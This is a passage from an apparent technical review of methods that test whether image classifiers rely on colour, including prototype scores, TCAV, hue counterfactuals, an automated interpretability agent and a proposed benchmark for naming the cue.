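where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $g_{j,k}$ is the similarity of prototype $j$ to image $k$ and $\hat{g}_{i,j,k}$ the similarity after altering property $i$, the importance of that property in that image is the drop

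$$\phi_{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat{g}_{i,j,k}.$$

Nauta and colleagues compare the same patch before and after the change. For a general score, they average the drops over all training images, weighted by the original similarity:

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \frac{\sum_k \phi_{i,j,k}\, g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}.$$

The weights reduce the influence of images that do not contain the prototype. Suppose a hue shift lowers the similarity by 1.2 in an image with a similarity of 4, and by 0.1 in an image with a similarity of 1. The weighted average drop is 0.98, whereas a plain average would be 0.65.

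Nauta and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species, and it reached 78.3% accuracy. Saturation and contrast had little influence on most prototypes. The influence of shape, texture and especially hue varied widely, from a great deal for some prototypes to hardly any for others. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked alike, but two depended on hue, one on texture and one on shape and contrast.

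One prototype showed webbed red feet, and hue had a much higher importance score than shape. The most similar test photographs from other species showed red feet that were not webbed, which supports the scores. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue had a low score. Its closest matches from other species had dark eyes with light and dark stripes around them. These examples are convincing, but Nauta and colleagues selected them for illustration and had no ground truth for any prototype.

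Their statistical check is less convincing. They compared the general scores from the training images with those from the test images and reported no significant difference. But the p-values they give are far below 0.05, which would normally indicate a difference. A test of averages also wouldn't show whether each prototype keeps its own profile, which is the main question. Correlating the two sets of scores prototype by prototype would answer it.

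Nauta and colleagues made the five scores comparable by tuning the alterations until each one changed the network's internal features by the same average amount. As a result, the scores don't show how sensitive the network is to each property overall. If a network hardly reacted to hue, the tuning would produce a larger hue shift, and hue could then score as high as shape. The scores can still show which prototypes depend on hue more than others.

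Shifting hue also leaves pure white, grey and black unchanged, so a prototype that responded to white plumage would get a hue score of zero. For saturated colours, the shift can change brightness too, as it does in Zhou and colleagues' hue-shifted stripes. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap between texture and shape, because removing noise can slightly change an outline.

### Testing colour as a concept

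TCAV can measure a classifier's sensitivity to red if the user supplies pictures of red things and others for comparison. The direction it finds for "more red" depends heavily on both groups of pictures. Strawberries and fire engines look shiny as well as red in photographs, so the direction may reflect either property.

A safer concept set consists of varied objects painted red, with the same objects in other colours as the comparison group. The two groups then differ only in colour, provided that their luminance matches. In the hand-made example, the layer can be the image itself. If the concept pictures are plain red and the comparison pictures plain black, the direction is (1, 0, 0) at each of the 100 pixels. Multiplying by the gradient and adding up gives 100 for the colour classifier. For the shape classifier, whose template has 10 positive and 90 negative pixels, the result is

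$$0.299 \times (10 - 90) \approx -23.9.$$

The TCAV scores are therefore 1 and 0, and the user might conclude that the shape classifier treats red as evidence against the class. If the comparison pictures are grey with the same luminance as the red, the products are 100 and 0, which correctly shows that the shape classifier does not react to colour. Its TCAV score is still 0 because TCAV counts only positive products, so the user needs to look at the size of the products to tell no influence from a negative one.

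Random controls show how high a score can be by chance. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so even a random direction gets a TCAV score of 1 about half the time. The user should therefore fit many directions that separate one random group of pictures from another, and many red directions from different samples of the red pictures. Red matters if the red directions' scores differ clearly from the random ones. The user should also check that each red direction separates new red pictures from the comparison group. If it does no better than guessing, the layer does not represent red in a way that TCAV can use. This may have happened with the blurred backgrounds that TCAV failed to detect.

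### Counterfactual images that change colour alone

An ordinary counterfactual image may change an object's colour and outline together. To test colour, the user can restrict the search to repainted versions of the object. Let $T_h$ turn the object's hue by an angle $h$ while preserving its luminance and shading. The smallest turn that changes the prediction is

$$h^* = \min\{|h| : \mathrm{class}(T_h(x)) \neq \mathrm{class}(x)\}.$$

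The original and the repainted copy at $h^*$ form a pair that a viewer can understand without a heatmap. If no hue rotation changes the prediction, the decision does not depend on the object's hue alone, although hue could still matter in combination with other cues. Rotating the hue has no effect on a grey or white object, so the user has to add colour instead.

Changing only the object also prevents a problem in the study by Sixt and colleagues, where slight changes to the background led some viewers to think the background mattered. A second pair, with the original colour and another class's shape, would show whether shape could also change the prediction.

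A test can also vary the amount of colour instead of the hue. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) introduces line drawings in which the share of the object's pixels that have a given colour varies from 0% to 100% in 13 steps. The drawings include objects in their usual colour, the same objects in an unusual colour, and shapes that have no usual colour. A classifier's scores on these drawings would show how much red it needs, and whether it needs less for an apple than for a plain shape.

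The drawings were made for vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images and can describe their own rules for using colour terms. *When to Call an Apple Red* reports that these models, unlike people, do not follow the rules they state. A model's statement that it used colour therefore needs the same checks as any other explanation.

### An agent that proposes the cue

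In all of these procedures, a person chose to test colour. The agent of Li and colleagues is a language model that runs its own experiments on a classifier, and it has to propose colour itself. Of the 130 models in their benchmark, 25 depend on colour. Each of these detects a bus, umbrella, tie, kite or frisbee, and responds more strongly when the object is a particular colour (red, green, blue, black or white).

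Let $O(x)$ be the score from a model's object detector. If the object is present but lacks the planted attribute, the model's score, in the formula of Li and colleagues, falls to

$$C(x) = (1 - \alpha)\,O(x).$$

A blue bus that the detector scores at 0.8 gets 0.08 from the model biased towards red buses when $\alpha = 0.9$, and 0.4 when $\alpha = 0.5$. At a discount of about 0.7, the accuracy of the colour models fell below 20%, so the planted colours clearly affected their behaviour.

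Li and colleagues measure how well the agent's conclusion predicts the model's scores. As in the agent's self-check, an image generator makes images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right, in this case ten of each. The predictiveness score is the share of images whose scores fall on the expected side of a threshold. In the later rounds, the predictiveness scores of the agent's conclusions approached those of the true descriptions, and were higher for the strong discount than for the weak one. Li and colleagues show these scores only as graphs and give no number for how often the agent named the planted colour. The agent's own evaluation scores for the colour models rose over successive rounds.

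In a separate comparison, a language model judged whether the agent's conclusion or a competing method's was closer to the true description. It chose the agent's in about 60% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

A description can predict the scores well and still name the wrong cue. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to red buses, but the agent concludes that it gives them to London double-deckers. The generator would then draw red buses, which would score high even though the number of decks was irrelevant. The agent made a similar mistake with a detector that gave higher scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach. It concluded that traditional park benches scored higher, presumably because many of them are wooden.

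That detector was one of ten extra models, each with two planted attributes. When a model required both attributes, the agent found both in four of five cases, while an earlier agent without the self-check found both in none. When either attribute was enough, the agent found both in only one of five cases. A classifier may likewise accept either the right colour or the right shape, and a search that stops at the first answer would miss the other.

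The agent's instructions make colour an obvious thing to test, although they do not reveal the planted cue. They give a dog classifier that prefers white dogs as an example of a bias, and they suggest changing an object's colour as a way of editing images.

The benchmark cannot measure how often an agent reports a bias in a model that has none, because every model has a planted attribute and the agent is told to find biases. Generated images can also be unreliable for judging a cue's strength. In a test of whether CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, the average scores were 0.22 with a classroom and 0.17 without one on generated images, but 0.25 and 0.23 on real images.

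### Written reports without training images

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that produces a written report on a classifier without using its training data. The program searches for words that make an image generator draw pictures the classifier assigns strongly to one class. A language model then captions 50 of these pictures and writes the report from the captions.

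This could reveal a preference for red if most of the pictures were red and the captions mentioned it. But an image generator may draw red fire engines whether or not their colour affects the classifier's output. Carnemolla and colleagues partly addressed such errors by adding the main cue in each report to the generator's prompt, which increased the classifier's response.

The DEXTER paper includes no test on a planted colour cue. In a study, 100 participants compared DEXTER's pictures with heatmaps. They preferred an older method, DiffExplainer, for matching shape, texture and colour, and DEXTER for matching meaning and context. The bias reports concerned gender in classifiers that estimate age. Participants gave the reports average ratings of 4.10 to 4.20 out of 5 for a classifier trained on unbalanced data, and 3.88 to 3.89 for one trained on balanced data. The balanced classifier is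 a useful control, but these ratings do not show how often the reports on it described a bias that was absent.

### What the user has to supply

| Method | Needed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MC-RISE | A set of fill colours | One map per colour |
| Channel masks | Nothing about colour | One map per channel |
| Prototype scores | A prototype network and a list of properties to alter | A score for each property |
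| TCAV | Example images of the colour and a comparison group | A score for a whole class |
| Colour counterfactuals | The object's outline and the new colours | Pairs of images with their predictions |
| Li and colleagues' agent | The name of the class, and tools for making and editing images | A written conclusion |
| DEXTER | Access to the classifier's gradients and an image generator | A written report |

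With integrated gradients, the user makes a comparable choice by selecting a greyscale copy as the baseline. The methods lower in the table require the user to know less about the cue, but they depend on other models that may introduce their own errors. The agent is also slow, taking 10 to 20 minutes per round, and ten rounds cost up to about three dollars.

### A fair test for naming the cue

A fair comparison could use one set of images with every combination of colour and shape. The experimenter would train one group of networks to label the images by colour and another to label them by shape, starting the networks in each group from different random weights. A third group could label the images by brightness, since the test might otherwise miss a method that mistakes brightness for hue.

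Before the test, the experimenter has to confirm which cue each network uses. If this check repaints objects in the same way as one of the explanation methods, that method will tend to agree with the ground truth. The experimenter can avoid giving that method an advantage by using a different kind of alteration or a network with hand-set weights.

The experimenter then has to turn each method's output into an answer from the same list: colour, shape, brightness, another property or "cannot tell". MC-RISE needs a rule for this, such as recording "colour" when fills of equal luminance have clearly different effects. For prototypes, the answer can depend on whether the hue or shape score is larger, as long as the alterations have the same strength for all networks. For written conclusions, a judge who does not know the network's cue can pick the matching answer. The experimenter should set all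 thresholds on separate networks.

Two numbers summarise the answers. The hit rate $H$ is the share of colour networks for which the method answers "colour", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of the other networks for which it does the same. Their difference,

$$J = H - F,$$

is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that always answers "colour". A method that names colour for 27 of 30 colour networks and 6 of 30 others has a hit rate of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a $J$ of 0.7. With so few networks, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate still runs from about 10% to 37%.

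False alarms matter more when colour-dependent classifiers are rare. If one classifier in twenty depended on colour, the probability that this method was right when it answered "colour" would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.19.$$

About four in five of its warnings would be wrong, although it recognises nine in ten colour networks.

The comparison should also include the simplest procedure, repainting the objects and counting how many predictions change. MC-RISE runs the classifier 8,000 times per image, so it should provide something that a few repainted copies do not, such as the position of the decisive colour in a crowded scene.

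Finally, the experimenter could run the test once with colour among the suggested answers and once without any list. Without the list, the user of MC-RISE or TCAV still has to think of colour before the method can test it, while an agent has to propose colour itself. Reporting the two results separately would show whether a method can discover a colour cue or only confirm one.
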